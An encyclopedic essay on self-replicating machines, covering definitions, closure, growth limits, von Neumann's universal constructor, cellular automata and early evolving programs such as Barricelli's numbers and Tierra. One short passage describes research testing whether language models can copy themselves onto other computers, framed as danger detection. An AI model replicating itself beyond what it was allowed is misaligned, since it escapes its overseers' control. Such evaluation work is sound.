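# Self-replicating machines: the research programmes and the reasons given for them

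## What a self-replicating machine is and the kinds of reasons for building one

A self-replicating machine can, in a suitable environment, produce a working copy of itself that can do the same. Animals, plants and bacteria do this. Mathematicians, programmers, roboticists, space engineers, chemists and lately AI researchers have studied whether artefacts can do it too, and with how much help. This work dates from the late 1940s, when the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann first treated the question rigorously. Its results include computer programs that multiply in memory, small robots that assemble other small robots from prepared modules, and detailed plans for lunar factories that nobody has built.

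The idea of a self-replicating machine is older than the computer. Samuel Butler argued in the novel *Erewhon* (1872) that machines already had a reproductive system, with humans as part of it. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined self-repairing, self-reproducing habitats that would keep generations of people alive on the way to other stars.

### What counts as a copy

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of physical replicators and designs for them, gives the broadest definition in use. At its simplest, the definition covers anything that produces a copy of itself. Taken literally, this includes a falling domino that makes the next one fall, a fire that spreads, and a robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself.

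Other definitions are narrower. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject by the artificial-life researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, reserves the term for a machine or manufacturing plant that collects and processes the raw materials for its copy. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Johns Hopkins University roboticists Gregory Chirikjian and Jackrit Suthakorn require only that a robot assemble an exact copy of itself from passive components. Self-replicating robots have existed since the early 2000s by the Johns Hopkins definition, but nobody has yet built a large machine that meets Taylor and Dorin's.

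Growing crystals are an old problem for definitions of self-replication, because a small crystal in the right solution adds layer upon layer of the same lattice. In a passage that Taylor reproduces in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, von Neumann conceded that crystals are "self-reproductive by any naive definition of self-reproduction", but added that nobody is willing to call them self-reproductive. He therefore required heritable mutation, meaning that the copy must be able to differ from its parent and pass the difference on. This suited von Neumann, who wanted machines that could grow more complex over the generations. It would also exclude a factory that made perfect copies of itself forever, which seems too strict. Freitas and Merkle avoid this problem by using "reproduction" for copying with heritable variation and "replication" for copying without it, though many writers use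 the two words interchangeably.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who built self-copying wooden blocks in the 1950s, used a different test. He held that a replicator must have definite boundaries, which a crystal lacks. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) makes much the same objection to crystals and snowflakes, saying that they grow in regular patterns without discernible individuals. This is probably the more useful test for machines, because copies can be counted only if they are distinct individuals.

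Penrose's blocks also show how replication differs from self-assembly, in which parts join because of their shapes or charges and need no earlier specimen. The simplest set had two types of block, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the 1950s, loose blocks shaken in a narrow channel collided but never linked. When Penrose added a linked A-B pair, the same shaking produced more A-B pairs, and adding a B-A pair produced more B-A pairs. The process counts as copying because the pair already present determined which kind formed.

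Self-repair is easier to distinguish from replication. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a paper on a proposed lunar factory, list five things a machine may do: produce something else, replicate, grow in mass, evolve in structure or function, and repair itself. Only replication produces another copy of the machine. As Freitas and Merkle point out, a machine could continually regenerate all its own components, a property biologists call autopoiesis, and still be unable to make a second machine.

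Freitas and Merkle cite the remark that a letter is "a self-replicating machine in an environment of photocopiers". The letter provides the pattern and the photocopier does the copying, just as a computer does when somebody duplicates a document on it. Taylor calls this assisted reproduction, which needs auxiliary machinery, and distinguishes it from auto-reproduction, which needs only the object and the physical laws of its world. A computer virus falls somewhere between the two, because it contains the instructions for its own copying but needs somebody else's processor and operating system to execute them.

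### What the surroundings supply

Every replicator depends on something outside itself, so a better definition does not remove the awkwardness. Taylor and Dorin write, "No system is truly self-reproducing." A suitable structure and a suitable environment produce the copy together. Butler had already used this dependence to argue in favour of machines, pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumble bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

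The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse introduced a term for what a replicating system depends on, the *Rahmen* (German for "frame"), in *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On self-reproducing systems") (Zuse, 1967). Ten years earlier, in a Berlin lecture, he had sketched a workshop with enough different machines to make every one of them again. As Taylor and Dorin explain in *More Recent Developments*, the Rahmen is the environment in which a replicating system is viable, including all the outside facilities that provide its inputs and receive its outputs. It may hold raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The more elaborate the Rahmen a system needs, the less autonomous the system is. For Penrose's blocks, the Rahmen comprises the channel, whoever shakes it, and a stock of finished blocks.

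Zuse was flexible about what the machine itself had to include. He suspected that the most practical designs would leave the control system outside, in the Rahmen, and admitted that this raised the question of how far one could still call the result self-replicating.

Throughout the field, there is a trade-off between a machine's simplicity and the range of places where it can replicate. A machine can be very simple, like Penrose's blocks, if it relies mostly on physics and carefully arranged surroundings, but it will then replicate only in those surroundings. If it controls more of the process itself, it might replicate in more places, but it must be more complicated. Homer Jacobson, a chemist who built a replicator out of model railway cars in 1958, called the environments of such models "extremely arbitrary" and suggested rating each model by an "elegance factor", which would rise as its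 parts and its environment became simpler.

Von Neumann had noticed the same problem in designing such machines. Parts that are too large and capable make replication trivial by definition, as with the robot and the fuse, while parts that are too small leave the designer stuck on questions that come before replication. He offered no rule for choosing parts beyond common sense. A claim of self-replication therefore means little without a list of the parts the machine did not make, to show how much of itself it does make.

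### Closure

Engineers discuss that question in terms of closure. Production closure is the share of its own components that a replicator can make, and full closure means all of them. Material closure is the ability to gather all the raw materials for a copy from the surroundings. For example, a workshop that makes all its parts from delivered metal bar has full production closure but no material closure, while a machine that mines and smelts its own metal but cannot make its own microchips has material closure without full production closure.

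Freitas and Merkle instead distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. Information closure includes control, so a lunar plant that operators on Earth control by radio could make all its own parts and generate all its own power and still be only partly self-replicating.

Whether a design can reach full production closure at all depends on a kind of regress. Each part needs machinery to make it, that machinery has parts, and those need machinery too. Freitas and Zachary give the condition under which the regress stops. Suppose a first design has *n* parts, and each part obliges the designers to add, on average, *r* new parts in the equipment that makes it. The total is then

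n × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …).

If *r* is one or more, the sum grows without limit and the design never closes. Below one, the sum converges to n/(1 − r), so a thousand parts become two thousand when *r* is 0.5 and ten thousand when it is 0.9. The design therefore depends heavily on reusing the same few machines and standard parts for many jobs, as Zuse also advised.

There is little serious doubt that some finite set of machines can achieve closure. Freitas and Merkle, following an earlier writer named Friedman, argue that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories. This system includes people, but Freitas and Merkle answer that a system which produces all its own structure is self-replicating whoever controls it. For information closure, they cite computer viruses, which spread with no one in charge. Their answer is fair as a matter of terminology,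 but the factories show closure of matter and energy under human control, and the viruses show closure of control in surroundings that supply everything else. No artefact has yet combined closure of matter, energy and control. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history, still call a physical manufacturing replicator with full material closure "a distant dream".

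Closure percentages can also mislead, because a machine that makes 96% of its own mass may be much less than 96% of the way to independence. Freitas and Merkle report preliminary studies of space manufacturing which concluded that 90 to 96% closure was attainable, though for systems that were not meant to replicate. People in the field call the missing few per cent "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it. Typical vitamin parts are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little, so importing them looks cheap, but they are also the hardest things to make. Producing a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment.

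### Growth from a seed

People have to build the first unit, or seed. After that the number of machines depends on the doubling time, the time the system takes to double its number or mass. If N₀ machines start work and the doubling time is T, then after a time t there are

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A 10-tonne machine that makes 96% of its own mass would need 0.4 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. After ten doublings, there would be 1,024 machines with a combined mass of 10,240 tonnes. The 1,023 copies would have used about 409 tonnes of imports, 4% of the mass that shipping them whole would have required. Where freight is very expensive, such as on the Moon, this saving is most of the reason to build one.

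However, the imports needed double along with the machines. The first copy needs 0.4 tonnes, and the tenth doubling alone needs about 205. If the doubling time is a year and the supplier can send at most 20 tonnes a year, the number of machines doubles annually for six years, reaching 64. After that, the imports are enough for only 50 new machines a year, so there are 264 machines after ten years instead of 1,024. Without full closure, the machines can eventually multiply only as fast as the supply of imports allows.

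How short a doubling time has to be depends on the purpose. The mathematician Edward F. Moore, who proposed solar-powered "artificial living plants" in 1956, wanted them to double faster than money does at compound interest, since otherwise an investor would earn more from a bank. At 7% interest, money doubles in about ten years. The formula above assumes that each machine works alone on its own copy. The population grows slightly faster if all the machines work together on one copy at a time, because each new machine joins in sooner. Freitas and Zachary calculate that making N copies this way takes, at best, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N copying times, which multiplies the population by about 2.7 in each period instead of 2.

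Exponential growth ends in any finite environment, and there are usually several limits, including raw materials and space. Freitas and Zachary cite a geometrical argument that identical units packed on a flat surface can double only as many times as each unit has sides (four times for squares), because after that the inner units have no free edge to build on. The number of units then grows roughly with the square of time. They think that corridors for transport and communication through the interior could postpone this. Sunlight imposes a similar limit, since the energy needed to build a machine rises with its mass, while the energy it collects rises only with its surface area. Moore concluded that solar-powered replicators would have to be small or very thin, and gave his plants wheels or a propeller so that the offspring could move away from each other. Broken machines also take up space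 that the next generation needs, unless something clears them away or recycles them.

### Standard, evo and maker

Taylor and Dorin sort replicators into three kinds, according to what researchers want the machine to be able to do besides copy itself:

- A standard-replicator only makes faithful copies of itself.
- An evo-replicator makes copies that vary in heritable ways, so that it can evolve.
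- A maker-replicator can also manufacture other goods.

The kinds can overlap. Von Neumann intended his universal constructor both to manufacture and to evolve. It can build any machine made from a given set of parts, if it has a description of that machine. Most later researchers have wanted one or the other. Those who work on evo-replicators want unplanned characteristics to appear, while those who work on maker-replicators generally regard evolution as a hazard. Moore advised against giving his plants any capacity for it, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

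Maker-replicators tend to be large and intricate, because their designers start from the full list of things the machine must do. Evo-replicators tend to be short chains of a few simple units, which their designers hope will become more complex over time. These chains avoid most of the closure problem because the environment provides the units ready-made, but they cannot build anything else, and it is not known whether they could evolve that ability. Taylor and Dorin find that hardware projects have mostly aimed at maker-replicators and software projects at evo-replicators.

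### The reasons people give

Taylor and Dorin classify the motives separately from the kinds of machine, because people can want the same kind of machine for different reasons. The scientific goals are to understand how life began and how living organisms work in general. The commercial goals are to produce goods at an ever-increasing rate for the cost of a single seed machine, or to evolve useful software, from artificial intelligence to populated virtual worlds. The sociological goals cover two different concerns. One is that evolving machines may be an inevitable part of humanity's future, or may even displace humanity. The other is that self-reproducing machines might let people or their technological descendants settle other solar systems.

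These reasons set very different standards of success. Penrose's blocks were useful to someone asking how simple the first living things could have been, but they would be worthless as a factory. A commercial replicator has to meet Moore's test of doubling time and keep its supplied parts cheap, and even then the economics are uncertain. The physicist Freeman Dyson remarked in 1979 that exponential growth from one machine looks like getting "something for nothing", and asked whether self-reproducing machines could override the conventional wisdom of economists. Dyson did not know, and Taylor and Dorin think there is still no conclusive answer.

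Their list leaves out a fourth motive, which is to detect a danger while there is still time to act. Researchers who test whether language models can reproduce themselves on other computers may have no use for the copies themselves. Taylor and Dorin come close to this motive when they suggest that software replicators could be used to test ways to stop physical ones from evolving. They also quote the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, one of which requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to self-replicate in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. That principle is hard to apply without knowing which systems can replicate.

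With this motive, a failure to replicate is a good result, and often the more welcome one. The experimental setup matters even more than usual, though. If the experimenters give a system a spare computer, the passwords and instructions, its success is weak evidence that it could have obtained them unaided.

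## Von Neumann's universal constructor

Von Neumann became interested in self-replication through his work on computers. By the late 1940s he wanted general principles for designing machines far more complex than any that engineers had built, to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. *From Idea to Reality* stresses that self-reproduction and evolution were his means to that end. He knew that computers were still far simpler than brains. The ENIAC, one of the largest computers of the day, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes, while he estimated that a human brain had about ten billion neurons. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he suggested that engineers might already be near the limit of what they could design without a much better theory of information. If people could not design the machines they needed, a line of machines that grew more capable with each generation might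 eventually produce them.

### The puzzle of complication

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and the reason seems to apply to machines in general. For one automaton to make another, it must apparently contain a complete plan of the second, as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last, which would rule out self-replication. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become much more complicated. Von Neumann remarked that each view seems obvious when one adopts it, although the two contradict each other.

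Von Neumann resolved the contradiction by proposing a threshold in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), the text of a 1948 lecture. He proposed that automata below a certain level of complication can make only less complicated ones, while those above it can make copies of themselves or something more complicated. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) describes the threshold as a critical size for an automaton built from a given type of component.

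Von Neumann's threshold of complication was partly a guess. By "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, but he had no way to measure that, so he counted parts instead. He thought the threshold would lie in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He gave no derivation, and the number clearly depends on what counts as a part. He did establish the narrower claim that complication need not always decline, by describing a machine that makes another as complicated as itself.

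### Builder, copier, controller and description

The design adapts an idea Alan Turing developed in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes marks on a long tape. Turing proved that a single "universal" machine can simulate any other, however large, if its tape carries a description of the other machine. Turing's machines produce only marks, whereas von Neumann wanted a machine that would produce other machines made from the same kinds of parts as itself.

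Von Neumann imagined the machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds. In 1948 he described eight of these kinds to a small group of friends. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a muscle that contracted when stimulated, an organ that welded parts together and an organ that cut them apart. Two muscles could pull a pair of girders and a welding organ to the same point, and a signal to the welding organ would then join the girders. A long chain of girders could serve as a tape, on which a joint with a side piece attached meant 1 and a bare joint meant 0.

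The replicator has three working units and a description:

- The builder, A, reads the description of any machine made from these parts, collects the parts and assembles the machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without carrying it out.
- The controller, C, runs A and B in turn, attaches the new description to the new machine and releases the pair.

Write d(X) for the description of a machine X, and let the arrow mean "produces", with everything on the left remaining in place. Then

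A + d(X) → X

B + d(X) → d(X)

A + B + C + d(X) → X + d(X).

Here X can be any machine at all. Now call the combination A + B + C by the single letter D, and let X be D itself:

D + d(D) → D + d(D).

The new machine comes with its own description, so it can repeat the process. Neither the builder nor the copier could do this alone. Doubrovinski (2026) points out in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* that a builder given its own description makes a second builder, but the second has no description and can make nothing further. The copier duplicates any description it receives, but not itself.

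A machine that contains a complete description of itself appears to lead to an infinite regress, because the description should include a description of itself, and so on. For the grid model he designed later, von Neumann calculated that a straightforward description of a machine that fills N cells takes up at least 2N + 12 cells, because it needs a number for the state of each cell and punctuation between the numbers. A description that covered both the machine and itself would therefore have to be more than twice its own length, which is impossible.

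The scheme avoids the regress by using the description twice. d(D) describes only D. The builder follows it to make a new D, and the copier then duplicates it as a plain string of marks, so no description of d(D) is needed. The definitions are not circular either, because the designer can specify A, B and C completely before writing d(D), and attaching d(D) does not alter them.

Von Neumann also considered having a machine inspect itself and build from what it found. But inspecting a working machine means sending signals into it, which could activate other parts and change them before they were inspected. An inert description avoids this problem because it stays the same while the copier reads it. He also thought self-inspection would very likely lead to logical paradoxes, though he did not prove this.

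### How a change becomes heritable

The same scheme lets the replicator make other goods. Let F be any additional machine, and give D a description of both:

D + d(D + F) → D + F + d(D + F).

In Taylor and Dorin's terms this is a maker-replicator. It can also evolve, because a random change has different effects depending on where it falls. A change in the body of D will usually stop it from reproducing. Even if it does not, the offspring will lack the change, since the builder works from the description. A change in the part of the description that covers D will usually produce a sterile offspring. However, if the change falls in the part that covers F, and turns F into F′, the result is

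D + d(D + F′) → D + F′ + d(D + F′).

The offspring can still reproduce, and it passes on F′ instead of F. Von Neumann called this the typical non-lethal mutant. He compared the description to a gene and the copier to the mechanism that duplicates genetic material, five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA. He also saw that the comparison is imperfect, since a natural gene probably contains only general cues and not a full description of what it helps to produce.

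Dyson thought von Neumann's main insight about evolution was that more complex organisms do not need new basic machinery, only modified and longer instructions. In a 1979 passage quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, Dyson wrote that everything learned since 1948 "tends to confirm that von Neumann was right."

The result is incomplete for von Neumann's original purpose, though. The scheme shows that a machine can have more capable descendants, because F′ may be more complicated than F, but it gives no reason to expect random changes to produce a useful F′ among all the useless ones. Von Neumann listed evolution among his main questions but left it largely unanswered, partly because he lacked a good definition of the "efficiency" that was supposed to increase. Later researchers could at least test the inheritance mechanism. In *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*,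 Yinusa and Nehaniv altered the tape of a simulated replicator at several points and observed the effects over later generations.

### The cellular model

Shannon judged that the reservoir model would have been "tremendously difficult" to work out in detail, because its parts move about in real space. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid instead, and von Neumann worked on this version in 1952 and 1953. It is a cellular automaton, an endless sheet of square cells that all update together in discrete time steps. Each cell has 29 possible states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four nearest neighbours.

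| Kind of cell | Number of states | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 16 | Carries ordinary or special pulses in one of four directions |
| Confluent | 4 | Joins, splits and delays signals |
| Unexcitable | 1 | Serves as blank material |
| Sensitised | 8 | Marks the stages by which a blank cell becomes another kind |

The cells are fixed in place, so building a machine means changing their states. A pulse that reaches a blank cell sensitises it. Over the next three or four time steps, the presence or absence of further pulses determines which of nine kinds of cell it becomes. For example, three more consecutive pulses produce a confluent cell, while four steps without a pulse produce a transmission cell pointing right. Other pulses can turn working cells back into blanks. With these two operations, a machine can extend an arm of transmission cells into blank territory, set the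 cells at its tip, and withdraw the arm by erasing it.

The machine builds its offspring in an inactive state, because parts that were already running could interfere with the rest of the construction. It then starts the offspring with a pulse. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, includes this activation in the definition of a universal constructor, which has to build only assemblies of cells that start out inactive. "Universal" therefore does not mean that the machine can produce every possible pattern. Some patterns, which Moore called Garden-of-Eden configurations, can exist only if somebody places them on the grid at the start, because no earlier state of the grid leads to them.

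Von Neumann left the design unfinished when he died in 1957. Arthur Burks, a philosopher and computer designer who had worked with him, completed it and published it in 1966. *From Idea to Reality* cites an estimate from *Man Viewed as a Machine* (Kemeny, 1955), a *Scientific American* article, that one machine with its tape would need about 200,000 cells. Simulating the machine as it built a single offspring would need at least twice as many, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle.

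In 1968, Edgar Codd reduced the number of states per cell to eight, but Pesavento observes that having fewer states made the constructor more complex. Perrier and colleagues (1996) note that replication in Codd's version is still a special case of universal construction. James Thatcher filled in the parts that von Neumann had not worked out and simplified some of the components that Burks had outlined.

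A working implementation came only in the 1990s, when Umberto Pesavento published a simulation of the universal constructor that used modified rules. Two signal lines cannot simply cross on a flat grid, and von Neumann had needed an elaborate device to get messages past each other. According to the documentation of Golly, a program for running cellular automata, Renato Nobili added three states in 1994 that let signals cross, which made self-replicating machines much smaller. The documentation describes a design from that year, which runs under Nobili's 32-state rule, as the first implementation of von Neumann's idea. Golly also includes a complete replicator for the original 29-state automaton, so the logical claim no longer depends on a paper design, and anyone can watch the machine copy itself on a personal computer.

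### Langton's loops and trivial copying

In 1984 the American computer scientist Christopher Langton dropped the requirement of universal construction and published a much smaller replicator. It is a square loop of fewer than a hundred cells on a grid where each cell can take eight states. A sequence of signals circulates inside the loop, and a copy of each signal travels down an arm that sticks out from one corner. At the tip, the signals make the arm grow and then turn left. Because all the sides are the same length, the same short sequence builds each one. After enough turns the arm runs into itself and closes into a second loop, and the link between parent and offspring dissolves. The signals caught in the new loop keep circulating as its description.

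Like von Neumann's constructor, the loop both carries out and copies its description, but it can build only another loop and cannot evolve. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* dates the first loops that could evolve, called evoloops, to 1999.

*Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998), an overview of the field's first fifty years, places Langton's loop in a line of work that runs from von Neumann through Codd to several later designs, some even smaller than the loop. It is hard to say where this simplification should stop. The extreme case is a grid of two-state cells in which a cell switches on if any of its neighbours is on. A single "on" cell soon surrounds itself with copies, which make copies in turn. Somebody raised this example as an objection to von Neumann, and it is awkward because the cell fits the plain definition of a replicator.

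Burks replied in 1970 that a self-reproducing automaton must have some minimum complexity. Requiring universal construction would exclude the spreading cell, but also Langton's loop. Langton argued that it would exclude the earliest self-reproducing molecules too, since they were very unlikely to be universal constructors. He required only that the object direct its own copying and use its stored information in both of von Neumann's ways.

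This criterion seems better, because a bacterium that makes only bacteria is surely a replicator. But it is easier to recognise than to define, because someone has to decide which cells in a pattern are the description and which are the machinery, and an observer with loose enough standards could find both in almost anything.

### Computing power without replication

Von Neumann's replicator contains a universal computer, but a world in which a universal computer can run does not necessarily allow replicators, as Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*.

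Cotler and colleagues first had to define what it means for a cellular automaton to compute. Using one as a computer requires encoding a problem as a pattern of cells and decoding the answer afterwards, and a complex enough encoder could do all the computing itself. They therefore limit how much computing the encoder and decoder may do. Within that limit, they define two kinds of universality. An automaton is "locally universal" if it can run a universal Turing machine inside a finite region, which may grow as the machine needs more memory. It is "globally universal" if it can simulate every other cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension across the whole grid, using a simple encoding that keeps neighbouring regions together.

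Cotler and colleagues also needed a test for replication, which they present only as a necessary condition. To pass, a bounded pattern must go through changes lasting at least two time steps and give rise to any number of copies, each of which goes through the same changes. Langton's loops pass, but a cell that merely switches on and stays on does not. Passing does not make a pattern a replicator in any stronger sense. The weakness of the test helps their argument, because an automaton that fails even this test cannot support von Neumann's kind of replicator.

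Their counterexample is a one-dimensional row of cells along which the reading heads of Turing machines move. Each head can carry out any computation on its own stretch of the row. If two heads come close to each other, they halt. As a head leaves a cell, it marks the cell with an arrow showing which way it went, and a head that enters a cell marked by another head also halts. So no head can pass information to another, directly or by leaving a message. A lone head could still write out a description of itself, as programs in any universal system can, but no second head could read it and act on it. Cotler and colleagues compare this to a biology with transcription and translation but no replication.

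Cotler and colleagues' main theorem is that every globally universal automaton supports replicators that can also perform any computation, and that every automaton that supports such replicators is locally universal. Neither statement holds in reverse. They also prove that these replicators can exist in one dimension. They make von Neumann's machine place its offspring directly beside it, so that the whole process fits into a strip of fixed height, and then encode each column of the strip as a single cell with many more states.

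The counterexample is artificial, since its rules were designed to prevent communication. Cotler and colleagues acknowledge that most natural examples, including the Game of Life, have both kinds of universality, so their theorem does not rule out replicators in them. They do not know whether replication is possible in Rule 110, a very simple one-dimensional automaton that can run any computation. Their proof is best read as showing that von Neumann's machine needs, besides computing power, the ability to affect the cells around it in a way that sets another machine running.

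### Telling a self-builder from something copied

Doubrovinski addresses the problem of deciding which part of a pattern is the description. The proposal is to change the pattern and see what happens to the offspring. If offspring inherit a change, the changed part belongs to the code. If they do not, it belongs to the machine, because the code has rebuilt that part afresh. This turns von Neumann's account of mutation into a test. An object then counts as a self-reproducer if it meets four conditions:

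- It multiplies.
- It divides into a code and a machine in this way.
- The machine can be worked out from the code.
- Removing the machine stops the code from being copied.

The last condition deals with assisted copying. The letter among photocopiers fails it because the letter has no machinery of its own whose removal would stop the copying.

To recognise copies, and to say how far one part determines another, Doubrovinski uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a pattern x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Two patterns share information to the extent that describing them together takes less than describing them separately:

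I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

If y is an exact copy of x, the shortest program that outputs both is only slightly longer than the shortest program that outputs x alone, so the information they share is nearly all of K(x).

Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes the spreading cell and any rule that copies every pattern indiscriminately. The paper also proves, in an abstract model, that no criterion based only on the observed run can distinguish between a machine built from its description and one that the surroundings have copied, so the observer has to intervene. This result is useful for the whole subject because people often judge claims of replication from a film of the process.

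The definition should include von Neumann's replicator and exclude the builder and copier on their own, but Doubrovinski has shown this only under certain stated hypotheses, and part of it remains a conjecture. Measuring how much self-reproduction an object does is also difficult, because a very short program can sometimes find a complicated machine by trying every possibility, which makes the machine appear to contain almost no information. Doubrovinski instead proposes measuring the length of the shortest formal proof that some machinery can do the job of the object's own machine, a length that exhaustive search cannot reduce.

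### What the theory leaves out

Von Neumann acknowledged that he had left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half, by taking the elementary parts as given. In the reservoir, the parts are identical and always within reach, and the grid has no materials at all. Neither model includes mining, refining or the manufacture of components. In terms of closure, von Neumann solved the problem of information but assumed away that of matter. The physicist Frank Tipler later used the name "von Neumann probe" for self-copying spacecraft, but von Neumann's models contain almost nothing about how such a craft would make its parts.

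Both models also leave out energy. Von Neumann ignored fuel in the reservoir model and thought he might add a battery later as one more elementary part. In the grid, pulses travel any distance without using energy.

The replicator also cannot repair itself. One wrong cell in the wrong place can stop it, and it needs blank, undisturbed territory around it. A machine that builds several offspring must choose a new site for each, because otherwise it would start building on top of the first, which would by then be active. Von Neumann studied reliability separately. Shannon reports his proof that unreliable components can make up a reliable machine, if a bundle of lines carries each signal and most of the lines agree. In one example, reducing the chance of error from one in 200 to one in 10²⁰ took 60,000 times as many components. A replicator protected this way would also have to build all the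 extra components, and von Neumann never combined the two theories.

Von Neumann also did not explain where the first replicator would come from. His machine works only once it is complete, and so many parts are very unlikely to come together at random. He remarked that if one appeared by "any peculiar accident", there would soon be many. The Norwegian-Italian mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli, who joined von Neumann's group in Princeton as a visitor in 1953, started instead with simple units that could already copy themselves, and ran them on a computer to see whether anything more complicated would evolve.

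## Computer programs that copy themselves and evolve

Barricelli came to Princeton to test a biological theory called symbiogenesis. In the version he favoured, the genes in a cell descend from independent, virus-like organisms that joined together and came to depend on each other. Nobody could watch that happen in nature, but he could use a computer to run simple self-copying objects through thousands of generations and see whether they combined into anything like an organism. According to George Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, Barricelli started a run at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, using random numbers from a shuffled deck of cards. He worked at night because defence calculations occupied the computer during the day.

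### Numbers that need a helper

Barricelli's world was a row of squares, each empty or holding a positive or negative whole number. Each row determined the next. In his first version, which he worked out by hand, each number stayed in place and also copied itself as many squares away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers landed in the same square, a different number could replace them, which served as a mutation.

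Barricelli's numbers reproduced, passed on changes and competed for space, but those that spread best displaced the others. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he complained that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He thought the same was true of single genes, most of which exist in only two or three forms. But an association of *n* genes with two forms each has 2ⁿ varieties, or more than a million for 20 genes. He concluded that mutation and selection were not enough without something that made the simple replicators combine.

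He therefore changed the rule so that no number could reproduce alone. A number *n* now moves *n* squares without leaving a copy behind. If its new square held a different number *m* in the previous row, a second *n* appears *m* squares from where the first one started. Suppose square 10 holds a 3 and square 13 holds a 1. The 3 moves to square 13, and because a 1 was there, another 3 appears in square 11. The 1 moves to square 14 and does not reproduce, because that square was empty.

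Under this rule, a lone number only drifts along the row. Numbers keep multiplying only in groups whose spacing makes them land on each other's squares. Such groups formed within a few generations, even when Barricelli chose the starting row by tossing coins. He called them symbioorganisms, and insisted that they were neither alive nor mere models of living things.

On the Princeton computer, Barricelli ran rows of 512 squares for more than 5,000 generations. Groups swapped numbers, much as organisms exchange genes in sexual reproduction, and damaged groups could restore their pattern if enough neighbours survived. Some groups were parasites. The sequence 1, −2, 1, 1, −2 followed by a blank died out on its own, but multiplied next to the sequence 1, −1, which it gradually destroyed. He also put a group from generation 5,000 in the same row as one from generation 1,800 of the same experiment.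 The later group took over the whole row within 27 generations, so the groups had become better competitors, at least under the rules they had evolved under.

Evolution also tended to stop within a few hundred generations, because one variety filled the row and identical groups no longer produced the collisions that caused mutations. Barricelli got around this by using different mutation rules in different parts of a row and exchanging segments between parallel rows every 200 or 500 generations. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked and that it was more likely than not to fail with other combinations of rules.

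In 1959 and 1960 he tried to select groups of numbers for their ability to perform a task. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that when numbers from different groups were about to land in the same square, the groups now played a board game called Tac Tix for it. A stretch of 16 numbers in each group determined its moves. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill increased, but the results were inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted the improvement.

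The numbers in Barricelli's program multiply only because its rule copies them. His experiments therefore provide evidence about how existing replicators might combine, but little about how a replicator could arise from parts that do not copy themselves.

### Programs that compete for memory

A computer program can contain the instructions for copying itself. The simplest examples are quines, which print their own source code and date from the late 1960s. A quine generally contains a program and a quoted version of it, and uses the quoted version twice, as von Neumann's constructor does with its description. But a quine only prints text, and somebody has to run the result.

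The earliest known attempt to make self-copying programs evolve failed. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes how Fred Stahl, a mathematics student in Detroit, wrote an artificial universe for an IBM 650 computer in 1960. The universe was a ring of 1,350 memory locations, and any location with a nonzero value counted as matter. Stahl's program crawled forward, "eating" matter until it had found as many units as its own length, and then copied itself into the space behind it. The copying instruction sometimes made mistakes, so offspring could vary.

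In the run Stahl reported, the first program produced one offspring and began a second. The first offspring ate its unfinished sibling and later killed its parent by eating part of it. The surviving offspring was a sterile mutant, so the experiment ended. Stahl blamed the small universe, the slow computer and a mutation rate he had not tuned. He gave up after a biology professor showed no interest. Taylor thinks a lower mutation rate alone might have saved the population.

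Other programmers wrote self-copying programs that fought each other in memory, in the 1961 game Darwin and the 1984 game Core War, but these programs did not mutate. The evolution of self-copying programs became widely known through Tierra, a system by the American ecologist Tom Ray. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) justifies the work on the grounds that biologists have only one example of life to study, life on Earth, and cannot tell which of its features are general. Ray wrote the first replicator himself rather than trying to recreate the origin of life, and wanted to see whether it would diversify, as animals did in the Cambrian explosion.

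Most random changes to ordinary machine code break it, so Ray designed a simulated computer with a more forgiving language. This also ensured that the evolving programs could not spread to other machines. The language has only 32 instructions. Instead of jumping to a numbered memory address, a program searches nearby memory for a short pattern that complements one in its own code, roughly as molecules bind to matching shapes. The ancestor is 80 instructions long and works as follows:

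1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts their positions to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own simulated processor, and returns to step 2.

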